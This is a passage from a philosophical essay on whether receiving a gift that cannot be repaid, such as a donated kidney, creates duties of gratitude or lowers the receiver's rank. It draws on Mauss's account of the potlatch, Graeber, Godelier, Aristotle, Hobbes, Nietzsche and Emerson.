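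### Owing something that nobody may demand

For reasons like these, Christopher Heath Wellman rejects obligations of gratitude altogether. In *Gratitude as a virtue*, he argues that gratitude is a trait of character and that the language of duty describes it badly. He appeals to our reluctance to say that givers have a right to gratitude, to our judgments about what third parties may do, and to the suberogatory, the category of acts that are bad but not wrong. On this view, an ungrateful man has a defect of character but has violated no duty. The man who received the kidney can't be in default for failing to make an equal return, because he owed nothing, and a person with no money can be as grateful as anyone.

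This seems too lenient in some cases. Suppose the donor falls ill and needs someone to drive her to hospital twice a week. She asks the man, who has free afternoons, but he refuses because he would rather play golf. She could reasonably say that he has wronged her, not just that his character is disappointing. McConnell also questions Wellman's appeal to third parties, because a duty can exist even if outsiders may not enforce it. A man's duty to support a friend through a crisis comes from friendship and is a real duty, though no outsider may properly enforce it. Outsiders may stop him from assaulting his friend, but his duty not to do so has nothing to do with friendship. In *Duties of Gratitude*, Bruton (2003) likewise argues that Wellman's conception of duty is too narrow, but agrees with him that gratitude involves more than duties.

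Wellman also argues, as does the American philosopher Claudia Card, that grateful acts must come from natural inclination. Card adds that nobody can have a duty to do what can only be spontaneous, such as laughing at a joke. But the comparison is a poor one. A father may have to drag himself away from his daughter's birthday party to help someone who once helped him, and the effort doesn't make him ungrateful. Manela thinks someone who helps only when he feels like it is less grateful than the father. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "fair-weather gratitude".

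Manela keeps the obligation but weakens the right that goes with it. In his view a giver has an "imperfect right", which allows her to remonstrate with an ungrateful receiver but not to make demands of him. Segal explains that remonstrating means reminding someone of reasons he already has but isn't acting on, as the donor would if she asked her colleague whether he was really going to leave her to take the bus. Demanding means trying to enforce a claim. Manela thinks the receiver's latitude can disappear when a giver in need makes a reasonable request, or when he is about to harm her in a way that would be permissible towards a stranger.

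On Manela's account, the donor can't reproach her colleague for failing to do the impossible, such as producing a second kidney. But the benefit never shrinks, so each reasonable request might carry the same weight, and she could make a great many over thirty years. Segal's discussion of the two shopkeepers offers some protection against this. He names four conditions that together remove the man's latitude: she saved his life, he has had no other chance to show his gratitude, moving his shop is a small burden compared with the one it spares her, and she has asked. By the tenth request, a receiver has had nine earlier chances, so the second condition no longer holds, and a request to give up his career would fail the third. Segal doesn't claim to give a complete account of when latitude disappears, and there probably isn't a precise point at which a receiver has done enough.

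In *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, Adrienne Martin asks how a receiver can owe gratitude to one person in particular if that person has no claim to it. She answers that the giver has invested in the receiver. This normally gives the giver standing to urge gratitude but not to demand it, and to feel let down by ingratitude but not to resent it. She concludes that a debt of gratitude resembles a duty owed to someone but belongs to a different kind of relationship. Stephen Darwall thinks that givers can fittingly resent ingratitude, and Segal agrees. But Roberts and Telech worry that even a complaint compromises the spirit of generosity, unless the giver is also responsible for the receiver's moral education, as a parent is.

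They may be thinking of different failures. If the man who received the kidney never sends his colleague a card, she might feel let down, but resentment would seem petty. If he leaves her to take the bus to hospital, resentment seems fair. His failure to match her gift is not the reason for her disappointment or her resentment.

Card offered two ways of thinking about the receiver's position that avoid this emphasis on complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she suggested that receivers should see themselves as trustees rather than debtors. The giver has shown faith in the receiver by helping him, as a depositor does by handing over her money, so he needn't keep proving that he deserves it. This is an attractive description of how a receiver might feel, but it fits unrepayable benefits badly, since a trustee must eventually hand back what he holds. Card's other suggestion, in *Gratitude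 to the Decent Rescuer*, works better. She follows Hobbes in holding that the basic obligation of gratitude is to give the giver no good cause to regret having befriended one. Even a penniless receiver can meet this obligation in full, but a kidney recipient would fail it if he drank until the new kidney stopped working. The donor might also regret her gift if he won a promotion that she wanted, but she would not have good cause, because he would have done nothing wrong by winning it.

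The first step of the argument can therefore be accepted in a modest form. In *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, Attie-Picker rejects the common assumption that whenever one person has an obligation to another, the other is entitled to its fulfilment. If he is right, the man with the kidney can owe his colleague something even though she is entitled to nothing. But he owes it to her to avoid harming her, to help when she reasonably asks, and to give her no good cause for regret. Nobody measures these things against the worth of a kidney. Someone who accepts the first step in this sense and then says that only a return of equal worth discharges the debt has changed the meaning of "debt".

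### What grown children owe their parents

Parents usually give far more than their children can return, and they give much of it before the children can agree to anything. The American philosopher Jane English asked in a 1979 essay what grown children owe their parents, and answered "nothing". She meant that they have no debt to repay, though they can still have duties. Her argument depends on a difference between favours and friendship. Max asks Nina, a neighbour he barely knows, to take in his mail while he is away. When she later asks the same of him, he ought to agree, and doing so repays the favour. Friends help according to what one needs and the other can manage, without keeping count, and English thinks that grown children and their parents should do the same. A daughter should look after her frail father because they love each other and he needs her, however much or little he once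 spent on her.

English accepts that these duties can end. In one of her examples, parents stop speaking to their son Vance because he married outside their religion. After thirty years no love is left between them, and English concludes that Vance has no special duty to pay their medical bills.

A philosopher who believes in duties of gratitude can agree that Vance owes nothing. McConnell, for instance, holds that children owe their parents gratitude for bringing them up, but also that a giver's later wrongs can cancel gratitude that was once due. English's view and the gratitude view differ when the parents have done nothing wrong. Suppose a daughter moves abroad, finds her parents dull, and gradually stops answering their calls. On English's view, her duties fade with the friendship, even though she is the one who neglected it. If she owes them gratitude, their years of care still give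 her a reason to help when they fall ill. The gratitude view is more plausible here. English could reply that the daughter failed as a friend by letting the relationship lapse, but people often let friendships lapse, and few of us think we must then look after our former friends in old age.

Some critics of filial gratitude object that parents only do their duty. This objection has force if people never owe gratitude for what they were due. Segal's argument against that thesis applies well to parents, who can't fully do their duty to a child without caring what happens to it. People who accept the thesis can draw on a different argument, from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. He argued that a swimmer may owe a lifeguard no gratitude for saving him, since that was the lifeguard's job, but may owe him gratitude for having freely taken the job. Many parents chose their duties in a similar way, so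 their children may owe them gratitude for that choice.

Another objection is that young children can't refuse what their parents do for them. Kant held that nobody can benefit another person by forcing on him a gift that suits only the giver's idea of happiness, but he made an exception for young children in the passage that Mumbrú Mora quotes. The exception is reasonable because an infant has few settled aims for its parents to override, whereas an adult captive has many. This difference helps explain why a child might owe gratitude for unchosen benefits when a tyrant's prisoner does not. But the exception has a limit, because children grow up and acquire aims of their own. Segal imagines a man who proofreads a friend's short story and secretly rewrites it to improve its chances of publication. The friend has reason to be angry, not grateful, and a grown son might feel the same about a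 career that his father had quietly arranged for him.

The anthropologist David Graeber, in *Debt: The First 5,000 Years* (2011), retells a story about a father who treated upbringing as a debt. When the naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton turned twenty-one, his father billed him for everything his childhood had cost, including the fee of the doctor who delivered him. In Graeber's version, Seton paid and never spoke to his father again. Graeber thinks most people would find such a bill monstrous because two people who have settled their accounts are free to walk away from each other. By presenting it, the father suggested that he wanted nothing more to do with his son.

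A bill can list only what has a price. If Seton's father had ever sat up at night with him when he was sick, the bill couldn't include that, and if an upbringing creates a debt, Seton still owed this part of it after he paid. Yet he seems to have owed his father less gratitude after the bill arrived than before. A father who charges his son for the midwifery probably hasn't waived the rest of the debt, though a defender of the debt model might say he had. More likely, asking for payment changed what the earlier care had been, or at least ended the gratitude due for it. Some families are happy for all their members to feel indebted to one another, but those members don't bill each other.

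### Gratitude that becomes servile

Receivers can also be too grateful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Card thought grateful feelings towards someone who hasn't earned them may be a sign of servility or a lack of self-respect, and Manela calls this failing "overgratitude". But doing more than gratitude requires isn't always a fault. A rich woman who sends an extravagant present to thank a neighbour for feeding her cat may just enjoy sending presents. Segal mentions people who sincerely thank their boss for an ordinary cost-of-living rise, or a courier for bringing a pizza quickly. They don't owe this gratitude, but it isn't unfitting.

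Servility involves a mistake about what the other person did, or about one's own standing. The man who received his colleague's kidney is unlikely to overestimate what she did for him. He is more likely to be wrong about what follows from it. He might, for example, drop his objections to her proposals at work, or ask her permission before moving to another city. Neither would repay her for the kidney, and a friend who saw him doing these things would worry about him.

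People can also be grateful for things that were already theirs by right. One condition that Mumbrú Mora sets for gratitude on a Kantian view is that the supposed benefit must not be charity that arises from an injustice. Krabbendam, in *Affective Injustice in Positive Reactive Attitudes*, discusses the expectation that women should be grateful for their rights. A woman who meets this expectation has to put aside anger that continuing injustice may justify, and do emotional work for the comfort of men. Her thanks also imply that the rights were a gift that women received passively. Segal thinks people can owe gratitude for what was due to them, but his view does not support this expectation. He limits such gratitude to duties that require goodwill towards a particular person, such as rescue, and says that nobody owes others gratitude for respecting her control over her own body.

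Krabbendam's case differs from the kidney case because the people who expect thanks gave nothing of their own. But the debt model can make a receiver servile even when the benefit was real and the giver wants no deference. A receiver who believes he can never repay his debt can't know when he has done enough, because no concession reduces it. Card's test is easier to apply. The kidney recipient can ask whether he has given his colleague good cause to regret the operation, and voting against her budget at a meeting isn't good cause.

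## How unreturned gifts create rank

Seneca's stories and the comparison with loans both count against the fourth step of the argument from debt to deference, the claim that whoever cannot repay a debt stands below the creditor. But they concern how we ought to regard someone who can't repay. A defender of the step can point to societies where people who failed to return gifts did lose standing. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss (2016) collected the best-known evidence in *The Gift*, first published in French in 1925. He worked from published reports about Polynesia, Melanesia and the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, and from ancient Roman, Hindu and Germanic law.

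In the societies that Mauss studied, clans and families exchanged feasts, rites, military help and wives as well as goods, usually through their chiefs. In this gift exchange, people were obliged to give, to accept and to return, and refusing a gift or failing to invite somebody was like declaring war. When a child was born in Samoa, the husband's relatives brought pigs, canoes and hatchets, and the wife's relatives brought fine mats and cloth. Each side went home with what the other had brought. The parents ended up no richer, but they had the honour of seeing so much property piled up for their child. According to Mauss, a Samoan who made no return risked losing his *mana*, which means spiritual power but also prestige and authority.

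### The spirit of the thing given

Mauss wanted to know what force in a gift makes the receiver return it. He thought he had found the answer in what Tamati Ranaipiri, a Maori man, told the ethnographer Elsdon Best about the *hau*. Suppose you give me an article without fixing a price, and I give it to a third person, who later gives me something in return. Ranaipiri said that this second article is the *hau* of the one you gave me, so I must give it to you, and that if I kept it, I would suffer serious harm, or even die.

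Mauss took the hau to be a spirit in the thing given. He thought a Maori valuable carries something of its owner and of the land it came from, and that its hau follows each holder and tries to return home until the holder sends back something of equal or greater value. Whoever accepts a gift therefore accepts part of the giver's soul, which is dangerous to keep. Mauss adds that making the return gives the receiver authority and power over the first giver. Nothing in Ranaipiri's statement supports this last claim, which is the one that bears on rank. Ranaipiri predicts illness or death, which could strike a chief as easily as a commoner.

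Mauss called the third person's appearance the only obscure feature of the text. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *Stone Age Economics* that the third person was essential to its meaning. Using a new translation by the linguist Bruce Biggs, Sahlins read the statement in its original context, which was Ranaipiri's explanation of a hunting rite. Priests placed a talisman in the forest to make the birds plentiful, and the hunters later gave the priests some of the birds they caught. The story about gifts illustrated this rite. It needs three people because it concerns the profit that one person makes from another's gift, and two people would only exchange a gift and a return, without profit. On this view "hau" means something like "yield", and the rule is that if I pass on your gift and gain something from it, I shouldn't keep the gain.

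Two of Mauss's footnotes support Sahlins. In one, Mauss admits that he followed Best's translation even though Best had shortened it at the crucial point. In the other, he quotes a Maori dictionary that defines "hau" as a present returned in acknowledgement of a present received. That fits Ranaipiri's example, in which the hau is the article that came back, not something inside the article that was given. Mauss had separate evidence that Maori people thought stolen property could harm the thief, so he may have been right that they believed valuables kept a link with their owners. But the passage doesn't explain why people in general return gifts, and neither reading of it includes the idea that someone who fails to do so sinks in rank.

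### What happened at a potlatch

Mauss had much better evidence about rank from the Pacific Northwest. A potlatch is a feast at which a host gives away property to guests. Mauss wrote mainly about the potlatches of the Tlingit, Haida, Tsimshian and Kwakiutl (many of whom now call themselves Kwakwaka'wakw). These peoples fished and hunted along one of the richest coasts in the world, and did not farm. In winter they gathered in towns and spent their savings on weddings, funerals, initiations and the naming of heirs.

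A chief had to invite people from outside his own family and clan. A Tsimshian myth explains why he should leave nobody out. A chief's daughter gave birth to a boy, Little Otter, who took the form of an otter to catch fish and seals. His grandfather served the catch to the other chiefs and asked them not to kill the boy if they met him at sea. But he had forgotten to invite one chief, and that chief's people, who did not know Little Otter, shot him and took his seal. According to the myth, this is why people hold a great feast when a chief's son receives his name. The guests are partly witnesses, so that everyone will know who the child is.

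The host gave food, blankets, canoes and sometimes a copper, a decorated metal plate with its own name. Coppers rose in value as they passed through successive potlatches. Mauss reports that in about 1906–10 one was worth 9,000 woollen blankets at four dollars each, 6,000 button blankets, 50 canoes, hundreds of pieces of jewellery, 40 sewing machines, 25 phonographs and 50 masks. A host might also burn fish oil, blankets or even houses, or break a copper and throw it into the sea. Destroying property let him avoid seeming to want it back and challenge a rival to destroy as much. Mauss thought the host was also sacrificing to the dead and to the spirits.

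A guest invited to a potlatch had to come, accept his present and praise the food. The Tlingit called guests "women" if they put off coming for two years. At the Kwakiutl seal feast, guests had to eat the grease even though it made them vomit. By accepting, a guest took on what Mauss calls a burden, the duty to give a potlatch in his turn and return what he had received with interest, generally at 30 to 100 per cent a year. If he failed, he lost face. Mauss means this almost literally, since a chief could lose the right to wear a mask, carry a crest or embody an ancestral spirit in a dance. A chief who never gave a feast had a "rotten face". If one Kwakiutl chief broke a copper against another, the second chief's name stayed "broken" until he broke a copper of the same value.

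Mauss also claims that wealth and potlatch-giving came with a right to command the recipients. His evidence is largely names, titles and boasts, such as the saying that a chief "swallows the tribes" to whom he distributes his riches. This shows that givers claimed to be greater than receivers, but not that receivers took orders from them.

### Two chiefs and a doubling rule

To see how such a contest ends, suppose two chiefs take turns giving a potlatch, one each year, and each must give twice as many blankets as he last received. The richer chief can save 300 blankets a year and the poorer chief 100. Each passes on what he receives to his own people, as Mauss says a guest had to, so he can give only what he has saved. The richer chief begins with a gift of 50 blankets.

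| Year | Who gives | Blankets due | Blankets he has saved | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Richer chief | 50 | 300 | 250 |
| 2 | Poorer chief | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | Richer chief | 200 | 850 | 650 |
| 4 | Poorer chief | 400 | 300 | 100 short |

In the fourth year the poorer chief is 100 blankets short, and on Mauss's account he loses face unless he can borrow them. If he borrows them at 100 per cent, he will owe 200 a year later. He can pay 100 from that year's savings, but the remaining 100 will double again, so he will pay 100 blankets every year without clearing the loan or saving anything for his next potlatch. At 30 per cent he would repay the loan in two years, but by then he would have to answer a gift of 800 with one of 1,600.

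If the chiefs could keep the blankets they received, the poorer one would last until the sixth year, when he would have 1,150 and need 1,600. Under the original rule, he would also fail in the sixth year if he could save 300 a year like his rival, because he would have 1,300. Each chief's gift has to be four times his previous one, while his savings grow by the same amount every year, so one of them must soon fail. Even the richer chief would fail in the seventh year if his rival somehow kept up. The loser may be as rich as the winner and as willing to give, and may have lost only because it was his turn when the required gift became impossibly large.

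For the same reason, chiefs can't have doubled every gift for generations. Either most returns were much smaller, or people often failed to make them and kept their rank anyway. The rule Mauss describes looks more like a standard that rivals invoked when they wanted a contest than one that governed every gift.

### Charity and the unreturned gift in modern Europe

Mauss thought that some of this survived in France in his own day. He writes in his conclusion that an unreturned gift still makes the person who accepted it inferior, especially "when it is received without any spirit of return", and that charity still wounds the recipient. For evidence he mentions Emerson's essay on gifts, the Qur'an, rounds of drinks that grow more expensive, and a family in Lorraine who lived frugally all year and spent every penny on guests at weddings and funerals. He later uses his findings to defend social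 insurance.

This evidence is much thinner than his evidence about the potlatch, and most of it concerns hospitality between people of similar standing. His qualification about the spirit of return is also a large concession. If a receiver who would gladly make a return suffers less, or not at all, then being unable to make one isn't what lowers him. This is close to Seneca's view that a person with little to give is behind the giver only in fortune.

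The anthropologist Mary Douglas, in her foreword to another translation of Mauss's *The Gift* (2002), agrees that charity wounds, but she blames the giver's wish to be exempt from any return, which leaves the recipient outside all mutual ties. At a charitable foundation where she had worked, new staff soon learned that recipients did not like the giver, however cheerfully he gave. On her account, the foundation could do better by accepting something back, even if it was worth far less than the grant. The fourth step, by contrast, implies that anything short of full repayment leaves the receiver lower in rank.

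### Whether the potlatch was a system of loans

Mauss got much of his information about the Kwakiutl from Franz Boas, an American anthropologist who worked with a local collaborator, George Hunt. In an 1898 report, Boas described the potlatch as a system of credit. The host pays his debts in public, then invests what he has left by giving his guests presents. These are loans, which the guests must repay with interest some years later, to him or to his heirs. Boas remarked that people believed they owned many times the property that existed. If everyone had called in their loans at once, there would have been a panic, like a run on a bank.

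Mauss thought this was fairly accurate if words such as "debt" and "loan" were replaced with "presents given" and "presents returned". But a giver, unlike a lender, can't demand repayment, so the substitution changes the account of what the guests owed and what could happen to them. The photographer Edward Curtis, who also worked with Hunt, wrote in 1915 that the Kwakiutl kept potlatch gifts entirely separate from loans at interest, and that a man who had received a gift did not have to repay it. The anthropologists Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer argued similarly in *To Make My Name Good* (1967) that the high interest rates belonged to the loans a host used to gather property before his potlatch, and to dealings in coppers.

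This matters a great deal for the fourth step because, if Curtis was right, the man who fell into ruin because he could not repay double was a borrower who had agreed to the terms. His fate is evidence of how the Kwakiutl treated defaulters, not of how they treated a guest who had simply received blankets at a feast. Boas may also have had a reason to make the potlatch look like sound finance. Canada had banned it, and in the same passage he calls the host's purposes wise and worthy of praise.

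Curtis's account can't fully explain rivals who broke coppers against each other, since those challenges were public and ignoring one brought shame. But a man could be shamed this way without having received a gift. When one chief threw a copper into the sea, his rival had to destroy another. If he failed to, he lost standing because he had lost a contest in front of witnesses. Such a contest could start with a gift, but it didn't have to.

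### A potlatch in unusual times

Canada's ban on the potlatch lasted from 1885 to 1951. The authorities made few arrests until 1921, when they raided a potlatch held by the Kwakwaka'wakw chief Dan Cranmer and charged 45 people. Twenty went to prison, for two months on a first offence and three on a second. Because hosts and guests risked prison during the ban, they had reason to hold potlatches in secret or present them as something else.

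Helen Codere, an American anthropologist, traced other, earlier changes in *Fighting with Property* (1950), a history of Kwakiutl potlatches and warfare from 1792 to 1930. Disease killed a large part of the population in the nineteenth century, leaving many ranked positions without obvious heirs. The survivors earned more from trade and wages, and manufactured blankets were cheap enough to give away by the thousand. Colonial rule had also ended raiding, so ambitious men had fewer ways to win renown. Codere argued that potlatches grew larger and more competitive as a result, and people came to fight with property instead of weapons.

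Some of Mauss's own evidence fits this history. The speeches he cites from a potlatch at Fort Rupert in 1895 contrast wars of wealth with wars of blood, and he mentions a copper priced in phonographs, which did not exist a few generations earlier. Older potlatches may still have involved rivalry, and Codere's argument concerns only the Kwakiutl. But if she was right, their most extreme contests took place when unusually many positions were open and there was an unusual amount of property to compete with. Gifts may have decided a man's rank then because inheritance no longer settled it. Mauss himself called the potlatch a monstrous product of the ordinary system of presents, which fits the idea that it needed special conditions.

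### Graeber on precedent and custom

*On the Moral Grounds of Economic Relations* (Graeber, 2010) argues that people use the word "gift" for dealings that follow three different moral logics. Graeber calls them communism, exchange and hierarchy, and thinks all three occur in every society.

He uses "communism" to mean any dealing in which people give what they can and take what they need. If someone mending a pipe asks for a wrench, his workmate doesn't ask for anything in return. In exchange, each side keeps some track of what it has given and received, and tries to keep the two roughly equal. Laura Bohannan, an American anthropologist in rural Nigeria, learned that when her neighbours gave her eggs or okra, she had to give back something of about the same value. An exact equivalent would have suggested that she wanted nothing more to do with them.

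Graeber argues that hierarchy depends on precedent rather than on returns. When peasants argue with a lord about his share of the harvest, they cite what they paid last year and what their ancestors paid, not how much protection he has supplied lately, even though the arrangement is often justified as an exchange of food for protection. Xenophon reports that in the early Persian Empire the provinces competed to send the king their finest products. The king soon expected the same "gifts" every year, and they became tribute. Here the givers ended up with a lasting obligation, the reverse of what the fourth step would lead us to expect. Gifts from the rich to the poor can also set a precedent. A beggar who recognises someone who gave him a coin is more likely to hope for another than to plan to give it back.

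Graeber thinks that contests of generosity arise only between people who regard themselves as equals. He imagines an economist whose friend buys him an expensive dinner. The economist feels slightly diminished until he has returned the invitation, and may choose an even better restaurant. If Bill Gates paid, the economist would think he had got something for nothing and forget about it. If an eager student paid, he would think he was doing the student a favour by coming. The example is imaginary, and many people do find help from the rich hard to bear, but it is plausible enough to show that a receiver's discomfort doesn't simply increase with his inability to repay. The economist could never match Gates's spending, yet only his friend's dinner, which he could easily return, makes him uncomfortable.

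Several details in Mauss fit Graeber's account better than Mauss's own, because in each case the rank came first and determined what the gift meant. A Kwakiutl subject who received a blanket from his chief gave back two when someone in the chief's family married, but he was still a subject. When a chief destroyed property, the others did not necessarily have to match him if everyone already recognised him as superior. A man with an established position and earlier victories could sometimes refuse a gift without being disgraced, although he then had to give a richer feast himself.

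Mauss also says that a Kwakiutl, Haida or Tsimshian who made no return could become a slave. Graeber doubts this, and thinks Mauss took literally the boasts of aristocrats who competed by talking themselves up and their rivals down. One of Mauss's footnotes supports the doubt. Mauss relies mainly on the phrase "sells a slave", used of a man with bad credit who borrows, but the footnote also gives "commits his name" for the same act, which sounds like a figure of speech for pledging one's reputation. Graeber accepts that losing could still have grave consequences, and mentions an ancient report of Celtic nobles who killed themselves because they could not return a magnificent gift.

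Precedent explains how rank lasts better than how it begins. The Persian provinces were already subject to the king when they sent their presents, and Graeber says that some hierarchies start with conquest. He also allows for what he calls the heroic gift. Two people have been trading gifts as equals, and then one gives something so large that the other can't match it, which tips the relation towards hierarchy. So the defender of the fourth step has a case when the giver and receiver were competing as equals. A gift that can't be returned may then lower the receiver, though it may take custom or force to keep him there.

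### Debts to gods and rulers

People have often believed that they owe everything to the gods, with whom they cannot compete as equals. Mauss, who discussed this briefly, thought that people made some of their earliest contracts with gods and the dead, whom they regarded as the real owners of the world's goods. Among the Toradja of Celebes (now Sulawesi), a man had to pay the spirits before cutting his own wood or tilling his own soil. Mauss thought the arrangement favored people, since the gods gave a large thing in return for a small one.

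The French anthropologist Maurice Godelier rejected this picture of a bargain in *The Enigma of the Gift* (1996). In his view, people can't put the gods under an obligation, because the gods gave first and gave life itself. Nothing people offer could be worth as much, and the gods remain free to accept or refuse any offering. A sacrifice therefore acknowledges the debt without reducing it. Godelier thought this belief helped rulers when societies divided into classes. The Egyptian pharaoh was a god to his subjects, who believed his breath gave life to every creature. A subject who believed this could regard taxes and months of labour as a very small return for being alive.

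A subject who reasoned in this way would have accepted the whole argument from debt to deference. But the pharaoh had not given anyone life, so even a good argument that unrepayable benefits justify rank would not have justified his. His officials could also take the grain whether or not the farmer felt grateful. Godelier argues that force alone would have been a less stable basis for rule than force together with belief. That is probably true, although few Egyptian farmers left any record of what they thought. If so, the debt helps explain why people accepted a rank that already existed, but it remains unclear how much the debt did to create that rank.

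In Seneca's account, worshippers also owe the gods everything but need offer only goodwill, because the gods lack nothing. The subjects Godelier describes drew a different conclusion from a similar belief, because a king or priest could use what they produced, such as a tenth of the harvest. If a king or priest can persuade people that he is the giver, or that he collects on the giver's behalf, he can present his demands as requests for a small show of gratitude.

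### When a one-way gift lowers the receiver

The fourth step is too general. A Kwakiutl chief who could not answer a rival's copper lost rank because the two men were competing for it, witnesses had come to judge, and everyone present took a matching return or act of destruction as the test. Without these conditions, being unable to make a return does not lower a person's rank. The philosopher Jacques Derrida complained that Mauss's book deals with everything except the gift, and the complaint has some force here, since the chief was in a contest that he could not decline without losing. The man who received his colleague's kidney has not entered a contest. Nobody at their office expects him to give a kidney in return or thinks less of him because he hasn't. If the office did begin to treat him as her inferior, that would be a bad custom and would give him no reason to defer to her.

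One-way giving can also create rank more slowly, between people who never compete. Suppose that after the operation the kidney donor starts paying her colleague's rent, and continues until he can't manage without it. They both come to see the arrangement as normal. He begins to agree with her about everything, and their friends begin to ask her, not him, what the two of them will do. He now ranks slightly below her because he depends on her future payments, not because he hasn't repaid the kidney or last year's rent. If he won just enough money to return all her payments and did so, he would still need next month's rent from her. A better-paid job would help him more, even if he never repaid her.

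## Why receiving help can humiliate

A man who received a kidney from a colleague could keep all his standing at the office and still feel smaller whenever they meet, even if nobody else knew about the operation. Humiliation, in this sense, is a painful feeling of having been lowered, together with a judgement about oneself, such as that one is weak or incapable. That judgement can be false. The feeling can also be entirely private, whereas a person loses rank only if other people recognise the change. Humiliation differs from indebtedness because it involves thinking that one is less than one had believed, rather than that one must do something.

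If people regularly feel lowered by help they can't repay, a defender of the argument from debt to deference might argue that they are correctly perceiving their position, because someone who can't repay a debt really does stand below the creditor. This argument works only if the feeling depends on being unable to repay, and not on something else that often comes with help. Aristotle, Hobbes, Emerson and Nietzsche all thought that people can resent being helped, but they gave different reasons, and psychologists have since run experiments relevant to some of those reasons.

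### Aristotle on the shame of receiving

*Of high-mindedness*, a chapter of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (IV.3), describes a man who deserves the greatest honours and knows it. Translators also call him magnanimous or great-souled. He likes to confer benefits but is ashamed to receive them, since in Aristotle's view giving belongs to a superior and receiving to an inferior. If he does accept something, he tends to give back more, so that the original giver is in his debt. He hardly ever asks for favours. He remembers what he has done for others better than what they have done for him, and dislikes being reminded of what he has received. According to Aristotle, this is why the goddess Thetis did not mention to Zeus the services she had done him, and why Spartan envoys reminded the Athenians of the help Sparta had received from them, not the help it had given.

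A high-minded man usually responds to help by giving back more than he received. He can't do this when the benefit is unrepayable, such as a donated kidney, so he can only refuse it, avoid the donor or put her gift out of his mind. Refusing might kill him, and forgetting would make him ungrateful. Aristotle says only that high-minded men "seem" to remember selectively, so he may be reporting a common weakness of proud people without recommending it.

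The shame is hard to justify even by the high-minded man's own standards. Aristotle says that only a good person truly deserves honour, and that someone who thinks little of honour will think even less of wealth and power. Kidney failure is bad luck, and accepting a new kidney makes nobody less brave or just, so it gives the high-minded man no good reason to think less of himself. Aristotle could reply that giving well is an exercise of virtue, whereas receiving is something that happens to a person. That might make giving the finer act, but it wouldn't make the giver a better person than the receiver, who may have given to others before. Receiving well also takes some skill, as Seneca suggests when he compares it to catching a ball.

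Aristotle is more convincing as an observer of proud people. Someone whose good opinion of himself depends on always being the giver will find help hard to take, and a donated kidney may trouble him more than it would trouble a man who is used to needing others. If so, his shame comes from what he believed about himself before the operation, and repaying the kidney, even if he could, would not change that belief.

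### Hobbes on equals and superiors

Hobbes thought that the receiver's feelings depend on how he ranks the giver. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Difference of Manners", he considers a man who has received from someone he thinks his equal a greater benefit than he can hope to repay. The man will pretend to love the giver but secretly hate him, like a desperate debtor who avoids his creditor and wishes him somewhere he would never have to see him again. Hobbes's reason is that "benefits oblige, and obligation is thraldom" (bondage), and bondage to an equal is hateful. If the receiver has some hope of repaying the benefit, he will love the giver instead, and the two may compete to see who can do more for the other, which Hobbes calls the noblest and most profitable kind of contest.

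A benefit from an acknowledged superior also leads to love, even if the receiver can never repay it. He was already below the giver, so the obligation doesn't lower him further. If he accepts cheerfully, he honours the giver, which people generally count as a return.

Seneca thought that glad acceptance could repay any giver, but Hobbes thought it could repay only a superior. The likely reason is that cheerful acceptance honours the giver by admitting that he has more power. Someone who already looks up to the giver can admit this easily, but an equal doesn't want to. In the previous chapter, Hobbes says that a great gift honours the person who gets it, because the giver is buying protection and acknowledging power, but a little gift dishonours him, because it is alms and implies that he needs small amounts of help. On this view, a gift of any size can insult someone by what it implies about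 him.

The two colleagues are equals, and the man can never give a kidney back. Hobbes would expect him to act warmly towards her while privately hoping that she moves away. The word "thraldom" is the weak point in this explanation, because a donor gains no right to give her colleague orders and so he isn't in bondage to her. But a receiver who falsely believes that gratitude is a debt he can never reduce may well feel trapped by it. Hobbes may therefore have accurately described how people feel when they accept the first two steps of the argument from debt to deference. If so, their feelings can't be independent evidence for the fourth step.

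### Where Nietzsche disagrees

In Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra says that great obligations make people vengeful, not grateful, and that even a small kindness becomes "a gnawing worm" if the receiver doesn't forget it. He makes no exception for givers the receiver looks up to, or for favours the receiver could return. In an earlier speech, he warns of small-minded people who feel small in a greater man's presence. However gently the greater man treats them, they think he despises them, and they repay his kindness with secret harm.

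Hobbes and Nietzsche agree about a great benefit from an equal, so the case of the man with the kidney doesn't show which of them is right. But when the giver is far above the receiver, Hobbes expects love and Nietzsche expects revenge. Hobbes thinks a small favour between neighbours will lead to affection and perhaps a friendly rivalry, whereas Nietzsche's Zarathustra thinks the receiver may grow to resent it.

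Part of the disagreement disappears if we take Hobbes's word "acknowledge" to mean that people accept the giver's higher rank. The people around Zarathustra feel the difference in rank without accepting it. A servant who thought his master's position proper might be fond of him for a gift that would enrage a servant who thought himself as good as any master. On this reading, people resent help when it makes them feel an inequality that they reject. If so, help from the powerful should become harder to accept as more people come to believe that nobody is naturally their superior. Neither philosopher draws this conclusion, and it would be difficult to test. Graeber's example of an economist who would let Bill Gates buy him dinner and think no more about it suggests that some inequalities are too large or too familiar to hurt.

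Zarathustra is also a biased witness, because he speaks as a giver who is sure of his own greatness. A receiver who had harmed him might describe him as condescending. He shows some awareness of this in his advice. He says that he wounded a sufferer's pride by helping him, and that strangers and the poor should pick the fruit from his tree themselves, because this shames them less. They would owe him just as much, but they could choose when to take the fruit and would not have to face him.

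### Emerson on forgiving a giver

The American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson writes in *Gifts*, published in the magazine *The Dial* in 1843, that "We do not quite forgive a giver." He explains that people want to support themselves. He is sorry when a gift invades his independence or comes from someone who doesn't understand him. He is ashamed when a gift pleases him too much, because the giver may see that he loves the present and not her.

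But Emerson allows that we can receive anything from love, because that is a way of receiving it from ourselves. We object only to a person who "assumes to bestow". Timon was a rich man who expected gratitude for his generosity, and Emerson sympathises with those who took his presents and then hated him. He says they were thinking of the greater store from which the presents came. He calls the expectation of gratitude mean, and thinks that the person served has had bad luck and that whoever served him should be happy to get away unharmed.

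Emerson thought love removes the difficulty because friends look past what they have done for one another. Whatever a man does for his friend seems trivial to him beside what he knows the friend was ready to do for him. If the man who received the kidney is sure he would have given one of his own, he has no reason to feel like the lesser friend, though he will never have to prove it. Seneca reached much the same result by treating readiness as what a receiver owes. A less confident man gets no comfort from this. He may conclude after the operation that he would not have done the same for his donor, and then feel inferior because of what he has learned about his character. Giving her a kidney would change that, but so would becoming braver.

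### Help from similar and from richer people

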